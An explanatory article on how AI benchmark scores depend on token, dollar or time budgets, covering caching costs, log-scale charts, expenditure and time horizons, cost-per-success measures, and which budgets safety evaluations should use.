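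Predictions depend heavily on the assumption about p. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that n attempts per task don't determine the score at more than n attempts, however many tasks the benchmark has. For example, suppose a model solves 50% of tasks with one attempt at each. It may have an even chance on every task, or it may always solve half of them and never solve the rest. With 1,000 attempts per task, it would score practically 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. Testing a million more tasks once each would not distinguish the two cases, but a second attempt at each task would.

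The uncertainty in these predictions varies widely. Singh and Singh used the public data from *Large Language Monkeys* to study what 16 attempts per problem show about the failure rate after 1,000. The possible failure rates differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and by a factor of more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts per problem, the range on the MATH benchmark shrank to about 3%, so a moderately larger test can sometimes remove most of the uncertainty.

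They also checked the beta method. In three cases, its predicted failure rate was 4.5% to 29% above the top of the plausible range. In the fourth, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the prediction was at least 85 times too low. But the true failure rate after 1,000 attempts was only about 0.2%, so the forecast was off by about 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all of the remaining failure came from one of the 127 problems, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts.

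None of this applies to an agent that learns as it works. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which one attempt builds on another, as attempts do within a single run that lasts for weeks.

### Using the length of the task

In July 2026, AISI listed how to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question. It said it was developing forecasting methods but gave no forecast errors. Its work suggests that forecasts could use the tasks themselves as well as the curve, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. The fitted relationship is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

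This would explain why log-linear curves are common. If the lengths of a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget brings roughly the same number of new tasks within reach, until the longest ones are solved. An evaluator who knows how long the unsolved tasks take people could then estimate where the curve will bend, which a straight line through the early scores can't show. However, AISI's relationship has a lot of scatter and comes only from tasks that some agent has solved. It gives a rough idea of how many tokens a model would need for a longer task, if the model can do the task at all.

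## Tokens, dollars or time on the horizontal axis

Brown would accept tokens, money or time on the horizontal axis, but these can give very different pictures of the same run. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents worked for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens. On a time axis, their result would sit at 88 hours, the same place as a single agent working alone for 88 hours, although OpenAI used 10,000 of them. The token count doesn't settle the cost either. *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark based on a cooperative cooking game, lists GPT-6 Astra's prices as $1 per million tokens for text the model has recently read before and $50 per million for text it writes. At those prices, 130 billion tokens could cost anything from $130,000 to $6.5 million. (Neither figure is an estimate of what OpenAI paid.)

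### Which tokens count

A token axis shows how many tokens the model processed, and evaluators have to decide which ones to count. Artificial Analysis compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 by output tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted every token the tested model read or wrote, including its reasoning, but not the judge models' tokens.

For an agent, these counts can differ greatly. Each time the agent runs a command, the scaffold usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with the new result at the end. If each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect agents to tools, reports that while helping to build the study's software, an agent read 1.66 billion tokens, or 437 for every token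 it wrote.

Total tokens can therefore grow much faster than the number of steps. The highest turn limit in use for SWE-Bench Pro is five times the lowest, but 34 times the lowest when McFadyen and colleagues convert both to tokens. In their comparison for HLE, the typical budget of 64,000 tokens covers only output, while the raised budget of 5 million includes input, so the number of tokens the model could write grew by less than the 78-fold difference between the budgets.

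Tokens work best for comparing a model with itself, or with a close relative of similar size, because the count doesn't depend on prices or on how busy the servers are. They work badly across very different models because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and companies divide text into tokens differently.

Even for one model, using fewer tokens doesn't guarantee a lower bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens returned by an agent's tools raised the cost by 6.8%. The agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. Token use also varies widely between runs of the same task, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), so each point on the curve needs data from several runs.

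### How a 50-million-token run can cost $10

AISI reported that runs with a 50-million-token limit in its March 2026 cybersecurity study cost about $10 on average, with a maximum below $60. Irregular paid under $1 per run on its easier challenges, up to $20 on most others and nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

AISI's figures look too low. Slides from UT Austin use an example price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, 50 million tokens would cost at least $150. AISI doesn't explain the difference, but two likely reasons are that many runs ended early and that most of the input came from a cache.

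Caching works because most of what an agent reads is text it has already read. When a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored work and charge less for that text. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) separates fresh input, input written to the cache, input read from the cache and output because each has its own price. In the UT Austin example, input read from the cache costs $0.30 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price.

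This discount applies to nearly all of a coding agent's input. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of 665,453 steps by Claude and Codex agents, 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache. The share was 97.8% when a step followed directly from a tool's result and 83.2% when it followed a message from a person, because the stored text can expire while the agent waits for the person to reply. Automated evaluations don't have these waits, so 96% is a reasonable guess for AISI's runs.

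If we also assume that 1% of the tokens are output, a full run has 1.98 million tokens of fresh input, 47.52 million of cached input and 0.5 million of output. Ignoring the small surcharge for writing to the cache, its cost is

1.98 × $3 + 47.52 × $0.30 + 0.5 × $15 ≈ $28.

The table applies the same mix to the prices of some late-2026 models in DuoCook. AISI did not run these models in March.

| Price list | 50 million tokens, no caching | 50 million tokens, 96% of input cached |
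|---|---|---|
| UT Austin example | $156 | $28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $520 | $92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $260 | $46 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $64 | $12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $16 | $3 |

Early stopping alone probably can't explain AISI's $60 maximum. Without caching, $60 would buy only 19 million tokens at the example price, but AISI reports that some tasks needed up to 50 million. With caching, a full run would cost well under $60. The $10 average would then buy about 18 million tokens, so a typical run would have ended roughly a third of the way to the cap. That is plausible if runs ended when the agent succeeded, as they did in the closely related protocol that McFadyen and colleagues describe.

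This reconstruction depends on the price. A model priced at about $1 per million input tokens could stay under $60 without caching. But another figure supports it. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. That is about 80 cents per million tokens, which falls between the mix's cost of 55 cents at the UT Austin prices and 92 cents at Opus 5's.

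The gap between $10 and $60 also affects where to plot a result. An evaluator can plot a score at the budget the model was allowed or at the average amount it used, and for AISI's runs these may differ by a factor of three. Anyone estimating the cost of a hundred such runs needs the average.

### Prices and clocks

Dollars suit a buyer better than tokens because they put large models, small models and mixtures of the two on one scale, and allow a comparison with people's wages. But list prices are a poor substitute for the actual bill. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study in which the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons between models on particular tasks. A model with a lower list price can cost more overall if it thinks for longer. The scaffold also affects the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* notes that the cost of a finished software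 feature varied about 2.5-fold between scaffolds running the same model.

The same run can also have several prices. Providers offer discounts for requests that can wait, and their own costs depend on how many requests each chip handles at once. DuoCook reports paying more than the list price implied for one model accessed through OpenRouter, because OpenRouter may send requests to more expensive providers.

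Prices also change quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, after DeepSeek released R1. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that in September 2026, output from o1 cost $60 per million tokens and output from its successor o3 cost $8. Evaluators who use a dollar axis should therefore give the date of the prices and publish the number of each kind of token, so that readers can recalculate the cost later.

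Elapsed time is the natural axis for a user who is waiting for an answer or facing a deadline. Its main weakness is that it doesn't reflect the extra compute used when more agents run in parallel. It also depends on the provider's service. For example, GPT-5.4 became less available halfway through the EdgeBench experiment. An evaluator who plots time should at least state how many agents ran at once.

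### Experiments that use no tokens

In automated research, much of the cost may come from computation outside the model. Karpathy's autoresearch agent starts a five-minute training run after every edit, which its token count doesn't include. Two agents could use the same number of tokens while one ran ten times as many experiments. Elapsed time includes the wait for an experiment but doesn't reflect how many chips it used.

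METR counts all costs, including inference, human time and experiments. The total has to be in dollars, because training time and researchers' time can't be converted into tokens. METR (2026) applied this approach to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement by people takes very roughly $2,500 of labour, and compared human and agent performance at equal total spending.

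The way tokens are counted can change how important the experiments look. In one run from *Agentic-imodels* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried 87 machine-learning models and had GPT-4o test how easy they were to interpret. The agent used 1.2 million fresh tokens and 185.4 million cached ones, and the tests used about 4.4 million, or 2% of the total. If each cached token counts as a tenth of a fresh one, in line with its price, the tests' share rises to 18%. This figure doesn't adjust for the different prices of the two models.

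### What a straight line hides

Most of the charts in this debate have a logarithmic horizontal axis, because on a linear axis that extended to 100 million tokens, everything below 1 million would fit into the first hundredth of the width.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that such charts make the results look better than they are. A straight line on them means that each equal gain in score multiplies the budget by the same factor. In AISI's illustration, a score of 30% takes 50 million tokens, 25 times as many as a score of 5%. On the same line, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens, though the chart shows both 25-point gains as steps of the same size. With caching and the UT Austin prices, one attempt costs about $28 at 30% and $690 at 55%.

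Costs that multiply in this way are typical of brute force. Repeated sampling produced similar lines in *Large Language Monkeys*, so Ord argued that OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 could not show whether the models were doing anything better than brute force. He also complained that OpenAI had not tested the two models with the same amount of compute, which is essentially Brown's complaint about the benchmark grid.

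One reply is that prices are falling exponentially too. If each gain costs ten times as much as the last and prices fall tenfold every year, a fixed budget buys one more gain a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the fall using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted the equation

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time,

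where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)) and β₂ gives the change in cost at a fixed score. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on AIME problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, was 4.7, but it rests on only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall at all.

That price decline is fast enough to offset much of Ord's exponential, but it comes mostly from new models that need less computation for the same score, not from existing models becoming cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of only about 1.4 a year to cheaper hardware and about 3 to better algorithms, with competition also lowering prices. Meanwhile, the cost of reaching the highest available score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because record-setting models were larger or used more tokens.

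The measured rates are also far below the one in Brown's Stanford slides, where a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 a year later, a 10,000-fold fall. A fall that large would take four years at tenfold a year, and more than two and a half years even at 31-fold, the rate for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores. Gundlach and colleagues studied only three benchmarks, and costs in research mathematics may fall faster, but their results don't support a fall of that size within a year.

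Their data support Brown's complaint that a single score doesn't show how much was spent to get it. With the cost of running the benchmark held fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved over time about half as fast. On the AIME problems, the rate of improvement dropped by only about 15%. Greater spending may therefore account for a large part of the apparent progress on GPQA Diamond but little of it on AIME.

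Another reply to Ord is based on the shape of newer models' curves, since he regards a steeper curve or a higher plateau as better evidence of progress than a curve that has only moved to the left. But newer models had clearly steeper curves on only half of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, and Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in the gain per token. There is stronger evidence that newer models score higher at large budgets.

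The vertical axis matters as well. AISI measured models' time horizon on its cyber tasks, which is how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the time horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. Returns diminished, but much less than the straight line suggests. A steady increase in task length can also produce a straight line when the vertical axis shows the percentage of tasks solved, so readers can't tell from the line alone whether an agent is using brute force or working its way through longer jobs.

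Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's charts of growing task length leave out what the work costs. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents generally either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. This fits MirrorCode, where Opus 4.7 finished weeks of human work for $251 but every model failed the most complex programs. If the pattern is general, few users will pay the exponential costs Ord discusses, because more spending will usually stop helping before an agent becomes more expensive than a person. The far right of Brown's curves would then also be less useful for ordinary work.

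### Telling the model its budget

An evaluator can draw a curve by following one long run, as McFadyen and colleagues did, or by starting separate runs with different budgets. Brown suggests the second method as an option, in which the evaluator tells the model its budget in advance. People plan this way in timed exams, where a student short of time writes down whatever might earn marks. A model that expects 100 million tokens might use the first million to explore, so its score at that point would understate what it could do with a budget of 1 million.

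METR says the two methods are comparable only if an agent's actions depend on what has already happened and not on what it expects later. It recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored, but considers the size of the effect unclear.

*LLM Complexity* (2026) uses a variant of the single long run. The researchers had a model write 16,000 tokens of reasoning, cut it at various points from 1,000 tokens upwards, and asked for an answer based on each partial text. Since every budget uses the same reasoning, luck in the choice of approach can't make one budget look better than another. But the model wasn't told that it would have to answer after 1,000 tokens, so the left end of the curve may be too low.

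Gema and colleagues' experiment on irrelevant information comes close to testing announced budgets. R1's longer answers were less accurate, but this drop disappeared when the researchers told it how much to think. But confusing questions may have caused those longer answers, so the difference isn't necessarily due to better planning.

A cleaner test would take the same tasks and compare a long run's score at 1 million tokens with the score of runs whose announced limit was 1 million. Separate runs at 1, 10 and 100 million tokens would use at most 111 million in total, 11% more than the longest run alone. A curve with a separate run at every doubling of the budget would use up to twice as many tokens as a single long run. It would also be noisier, since a model might do worse at 20 million tokens than at 10 million because it chose a worse approach.

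## Summarising a performance curve in one number

Somebody usually has to make a decision based on a performance curve. A buyer has to choose between models whose curves may cross, and comparing 20 models on 10 benchmarks would require 200 curves. Tracking progress over several years is even harder, because a test that was difficult for GPT-2 is trivial for a recent model. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) created a common scale for this reason in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. GPT-2 scores 2 seconds on this scale, and o3 scores 110 minutes.

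A single number can sometimes summarise a performance curve with almost no loss. In a July 2026 note on measures of ability, METR considers a plain score good enough if the curve rises quickly and then goes flat, as long as the budget is reasonable. HealthBench fits that description, since every model levelled off within its usual budget. For other cases, METR lists five measures that use only the agent's curve and five that compare it with a human one, but mostly declines to say which is best.

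### Measures that use only the agent's curve

Let A(x) be an agent's score when it spends x dollars. (The same definitions work for tokens or hours.)

| Measure | Formula | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | A(B), for a chosen budget B | One point on the curve | All other budgets |
| Score at the plateau | A(x) where the slope falls below a chosen limit | The height at which the curve flattens | The cost of getting there |
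| Cost at a fixed score | A⁻¹(T), the least spending that reaches a target score T | One point on the curve | All other scores |
| Slope | Points gained per tenfold increase in x | The rate of improvement | The level |
| Score net of cost | The maximum over x of A(x) − x/v, if a point is worth v dollars | The best point for one buyer | The points other buyers would choose |

Suppose an agent with a budget of x dollars scores 40 + 10 log₁₀(x), for budgets of $1 or more. It scores 60 at $100 and 70 at $1,000. Most published evaluations report a score at one fixed budget, which gives little information about a curve that is still rising. A small budget can still be useful if a larger one would push every model close to 100%, where nobody could tell them apart.

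The invented agent's curve has no plateau on a logarithmic axis, so the location of any reported "plateau" depends on the cutoff the evaluator chooses. Each extra dollar adds fewer points than the one before, about 4.3/x points when the agent has already spent x dollars. An evaluator who stops when an extra dollar adds less than 0.01 points will stop at $434 and report a score of 66. With a cutoff of 0.001 points, the evaluator will stop at $4,343 and report 76.

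Gundlach and colleagues tracked falling prices by measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score. This measure fails when only the newer model can reach that score, because the older model then has no finite cost to compare.

The slope is useful when scores keep rising at large budgets, but an agent that scores 10 + 10 log₁₀(x) has the same slope as the first agent and scores 30 points lower at every budget. The right kind of slope also depends on the shape of the curve. If the curve is a power law, the elasticity is constant, meaning that spending 1% more always changes the score by the same percentage. The first agent's curve isn't a power law, and its elasticity falls from 0.11 at $1 to 0.06 at $1,000, so quoting either figure alone would mislead.

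To calculate score net of cost, the evaluator must decide how many dollars a point is worth. The formula in the table is the simplest case of METR's more general one, which allows any trade-off between score and money. If a point is worth $10, the invented agent should spend $43, and its net score is 52. If a point is worth $100, it should spend $434, and its net score is 62. The evaluator with the limit of 0.01 points per dollar also stopped at $434, because that limit means paying at most $100 for another point. Anyone who reports a practical plateau has therefore also chosen a dollar value for a point, usually without stating it.

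The price need not be the same for every point. For work that has to be reliable, going from 95% to 100% may be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. METR suggests converting the chance of success p to −log₁₀(1 − p), which counts the nines, so 90% becomes 1, 99% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3.

### Comparing the agent with people

Now suppose people doing the same task score H(x) = 10 + 20 log₁₀(x) with a budget of x dollars. They start lower than the agent but gain twice as much from each tenfold increase in spending.

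| Spending | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 | 30 |
| $100 | 60 | 50 |
| $250 | 64 | 58 |
| $1,000 | 70 | 70 |
| $10,000 | 80 | 90 |

The curves meet at $1,000. METR calls this the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people with the same money:

expenditure horizon = sup {x : A(x) ≥ H(x)}.

An evaluator can instead fix a target score T and divide the human cost of reaching it by the agent's cost, H⁻¹(T) / A⁻¹(T). A score of 60 costs $100 from the agent and about $316 from a person, so the ratio is 3.2. The ratio is 10 at a score of 50 and 1 at 70. It is the same at every score only if the two curves are parallel on a logarithmic cost axis.

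Another option is to fix the agent's budget, B, and calculate what it would cost to get the same result from people, H⁻¹(A(B)). This is $316 for a budget of $100 and $3,162 for a budget of $10,000. In the second case the agent costs about three times as much as the human work it replaces, but readers can't tell this from the $3,162 figure unless the budget is reported with it.

The last of these measures is the largest saving, the maximum over x of H⁻¹(A(x)) − x. In the example, the saving peaks at $250, where the agent does work that would have cost $500 if people had done it. Past that point, another dollar improves the score more if spent on people than on the agent. Reaching a score of 70 costs $1,000 with either the agent or people alone, but only $750 by spending $250 on the agent to reach 64 and then $500 on people to reach 70. This assumes that people can take over the agent's work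 and improve it as easily as if they had done it themselves.

The largest saving is closer than the expenditure horizon to what the agent is worth to a buyer, but METR prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate. In this example the horizon is four times the largest saving. The two would be closer if the agent made all its progress early and then stopped.

METR based the expenditure horizon partly on a model from *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks low apples cheaply but can't reach the higher ones, so it beats people on a small budget but runs out of apples before they do. This also explains why a laboratory can't double its gains by running a successful agent twice, because the first run has already found most of the improvements that the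 second could find. For the same reason, an agent's horizon will look shorter on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

The expenditure horizon becomes unstable when the two slopes are similar. If the invented agent gained 15 points per tenfold increase instead of 10, the curves would meet at $1 million, and if it gained 18, at a quadrillion dollars. An agent that beats people at every budget has no finite horizon, so only the cost ratio remains informative. In the cases METR cites, agents still win at small budgets and lose at large ones, but METR expects this to change.

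### The expenditure horizon on NanoGPT

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants cut the training time of a small language model from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026. For the human curve, METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost $2,500 in labour. The estimate comes partly from interviews with two prolific contestants, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every contribution from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six known records, so METR scaled them all up by 1.58, which gave 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

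This is an unreliable basis for comparison. On the six records, the model's estimates agreed only weakly with what the contestants remembered, and neither method includes the research papers that inspired some of the ideas. But the effort per 1% improvement seems to have stayed about the same as training times fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so a constant rate describes the human curve reasonably well over that range.

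Six models then worked on the problem alone, each for up to five days and $10,000, with 32 GPUs. They started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. METR had first tried an older starting point, but did not use those runs as evidence because the models had already learned some of the improvements that people had found since.

Timings vary from run to run, and the best of many noisy timings is partly luck. METR therefore took all the solutions with claimed progress and re-ran each one more than 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, and their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a speedup of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1%.

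METR also recalculated the horizons of the two best models with cheaper and more expensive human labour.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed human cost tenfold, from $1,000 to $10,000 per 1% improvement, raises Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest assumed cost GPT-5.5 has the higher horizon. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the agent's gain at the point where people overtake it. At $1,000 per 1%, people overtake Opus 4.8 when it has gained only 0.12%, before it finds its main improvements. At $2,500 they overtake it at 1.3%, and at $10,000 at 1.4%. The agent's curve is nearly flat by then, so the horizon is roughly the agent's total gain multiplied by the assumed human cost. A horizon of $3,300 therefore depends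 on METR's wage estimate as well as the agent's ability.

Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of most runs' cost, and METR thinks its agents ran far more of them than they needed. A more economical setup would move the agents' curves to the left, but the advantage of a flat curve is that this shift would hardly change where people overtake it.

The horizon also counts improvements that the contest's maintainer wouldn't accept. The maintainer would have merged changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but rejected some others as brittle, such as freezing part of the network once the model was very close to the target. People have put roughly $250,000 of labour into the contest, and METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on it so far. As The Decoder pointed out, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were already out but weren't tested, so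 the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

### A time horizon needs a budget

Kwa and colleagues' scale, the time horizon, also compares models with people, but in working time. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. Each model made about eight attempts per task. They turned every result into a success or a failure and fitted the curve

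P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time successful people took and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter.

The formula has no term for the token budget. Each model is tested at one token limit, so the horizon doesn't show how it would perform at others. It also omits near misses that a continuous score would have recorded. Leaving out the budget was harmless when Kwa and colleagues introduced the horizon, because they gave models enough tokens for success rates to level off. On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, success rates had not levelled off at 2.5 million tokens, and raising the cap to 50 million lengthened the frontier's 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

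The larger budget changes the apparent speed of progress as well. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. To see how much that matters, take a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months, which is AISI's earlier estimate for the small budget. It grows about sixfold in a year. A trend 60% steeper doubles every 2.9 months and grows about 17-fold. (The 4.7 months covers a longer period, so the second figure is only an illustration.)

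One comparison in AISI's post gives weaker support for the steeper trend. When the cap rose, a somewhat less capable model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The frontier's lead over it grew from 1.3 hours to 10, but the ratio between them grew only from 3 to 3.5, which would make a trend through these two points about 14% steeper. The numbers are rounded and AISI's trend uses more models, but most of the 60% increase in steepness must come from something other than this difference.

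AISI attributes the effect to the power law between a task's length and the tokens an agent needs, which has an exponent α of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The relationship holds even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. This suggests that long tasks require a minimum amount of work and that waste isn't the main reason they use more tokens. A low token cap cuts off these long tasks, and an agent has to complete them to get a long horizon.

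This can't be the whole explanation. If tokens were the only limit, a 20-fold increase in the cap would let an agent finish tasks 20^(1/α) times as long, which is 20 times for α = 1 and about 72 times for α = 0.7, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. Agents may fail at long tasks for other reasons, such as mistakes they never notice. The test may also be too short to show the full increase.

There is good evidence for the second possibility. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in the collection took people 12 hours and only six took 8 hours or more. A 14-hour horizon would lie beyond every task in the test. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt without the cap. A horizon is the task length at which a model starts to fail too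 often, so nobody can calculate one for a model that never fails. AISI said it kept the low cap partly for this reason and partly to keep results comparable over time. Its later estimates at 50 million tokens, which should carry wide margins of error, used a penalised fit, a statistical method that keeps estimates finite when failures are rare.

In AISI's example of a properly stated horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, using AISI's setup and 2.5 million tokens per task. Leaving out either the budget or the success rate can make consistent results look contradictory. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research put the horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, with 2 million tokens and a 50% success rate. If 80%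 horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons in cybersecurity too, these models' 80% horizons would be 30 to 45 minutes, about the same as the 40 minutes AISI found for its less capable model on a similar budget.

### The best available trade-offs

A compromise is to keep several points. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) recommended plotting every agent's accuracy against its cost and marking the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on both. They demonstrated this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, by comparing published agents with much simpler methods. Some of their results, averaged over five runs, are below.

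| Method | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation: a cheap model first, better ones if the code fails the example tests | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming: up to five GPT-4 attempts, with more randomness each time | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB, a debugging agent, with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, a tree-search agent, with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

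LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was less accurate. A ranking by accuracy alone would put LDB first by 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that evaluators have to control for cost even if they don't care about money, because otherwise they can't tell a clever design from one that just retries. Brown made much the same complaint about scaffolds two years later.

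One attempt with GPT-4 is not on the frontier, although nothing in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. This is because a user can do better by mixing two other methods. Sending 76% of problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost the same $1.93 and solve about 91%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw the frontier through the best mixtures as well as the best agents. The mixture is better only on average, so it doesn't much help someone with a single problem.

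The frontier shows the best accuracy available at each price, which is what a buyer needs. It shows much less about any particular model. Each agent usually appears as one point, so its own performance curve is missing, and an agent that narrowly misses the frontier counts the same as one that falls far short. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), on average less than a third of the models tested were on the frontier for a given benchmark.

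### The cost of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and accuracy into one figure. If an attempt at a problem costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds will pay

cost of a correct answer = C / R.

If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 40% of the time, a correct answer costs $5 on average. A model that can't solve the problem has an infinite cost, so Erol and colleagues add a human expert as a fallback and take the cheapest option for each problem. By this measure, the cost of solving a problem from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, halved about every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025. For the 2024 AIME, it halved every 7.1 months.

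Cost per success hides both the average cost of an attempt and the success rate, and it also depends on the budget. For example, if an agent's attempts cost an average of $1, $4 and $20 under three budgets, and it succeeds 5%, 40% and 50% of the time, each success costs $20, $10 and $40. With the smallest budget the agent rarely finishes, and with the largest it spends a lot on attempts that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell and then rose in this way on difficult cyber tasks, and they suggest using the lowest point to choose a budget. That suits a buyer, but in this example the budget with the lowest cost per success shows a 40% success rate for an agent that can reach 50%.

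A more serious problem is that using C / R means assuming someone can recognise a correct answer at no cost. Erol and colleagues found that voting among three or four answers brought no economic gain on any of their six benchmarks. The formula makes this almost inevitable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and two of three have to be right, the vote succeeds with probability 3p² − 2p³ and costs three times as much as a single attempt. Its cost per correct answer is therefore at least 2.67 times that of single attempts, whatever p is. But people take votes when they can't tell which answer is right, so they can't keep trying until one succeeds.

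The same assumption makes random guessing look excellent. Erol and colleagues had a small model pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond, a test with four options per question. This cost $0.00021 per correct answer, compared with $8.07 for the best real model. Most of the $8.07 is presumably the price of human experts for questions the real model never got right. Random guessing never incurs that cost, because it has a one-in-four chance of being right on every question. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding random guessers, or shuffling the options and giving credit only for consistent answers.

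They also suggest including the cost of checking. METR describes a measure of this kind from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. It adds the cost of the model's attempt, the cost of an expert's review, and the cost of having a person do the job if the attempt isn't good enough. Suppose a review costs $20 and a person charges $200. A $1 attempt that succeeds half the time then costs 1 + 20 + 100 = $121 on average, while a $10 attempt that succeeds 60% of the time costs 10 + 20 + 80 = $110, so the larger budget is better. Dividing the cost of an attempt by its success rate would have favoured the $1 attempt, at $2 per success compared with about $17.

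## Which budget a safety evaluation should use

A safety team can't ignore an agent that a buyer would reject as too expensive to run, because somebody else may be willing to pay for it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds as a common element of twelve safety policies from large AI developers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each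 step.

Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the two a safety buffer. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

### Cleared at one budget, over the line at another

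Brown argues that these policies treat a dangerous ability as a fixed property of a model, although it depends on how much the user spends. A state could spend more than $10 million on a single task, while evaluators usually spend less than $100 per attempt. A laboratory may therefore clear a model that would cross the threshold on a larger budget. Brown told No Priors that this is "a bit of an inconvenient truth". Many of the policies date from around the time of ChatGPT, when a bigger budget improved results little. Most still don't address which budget to use, though he thinks some do better than others. He declined to say whether laboratories should release such models anyway.

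Both of Brown's figures are realistic. Runs in the UK AI Security Institute's March study averaged about $10, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run could have cost millions at list prices.

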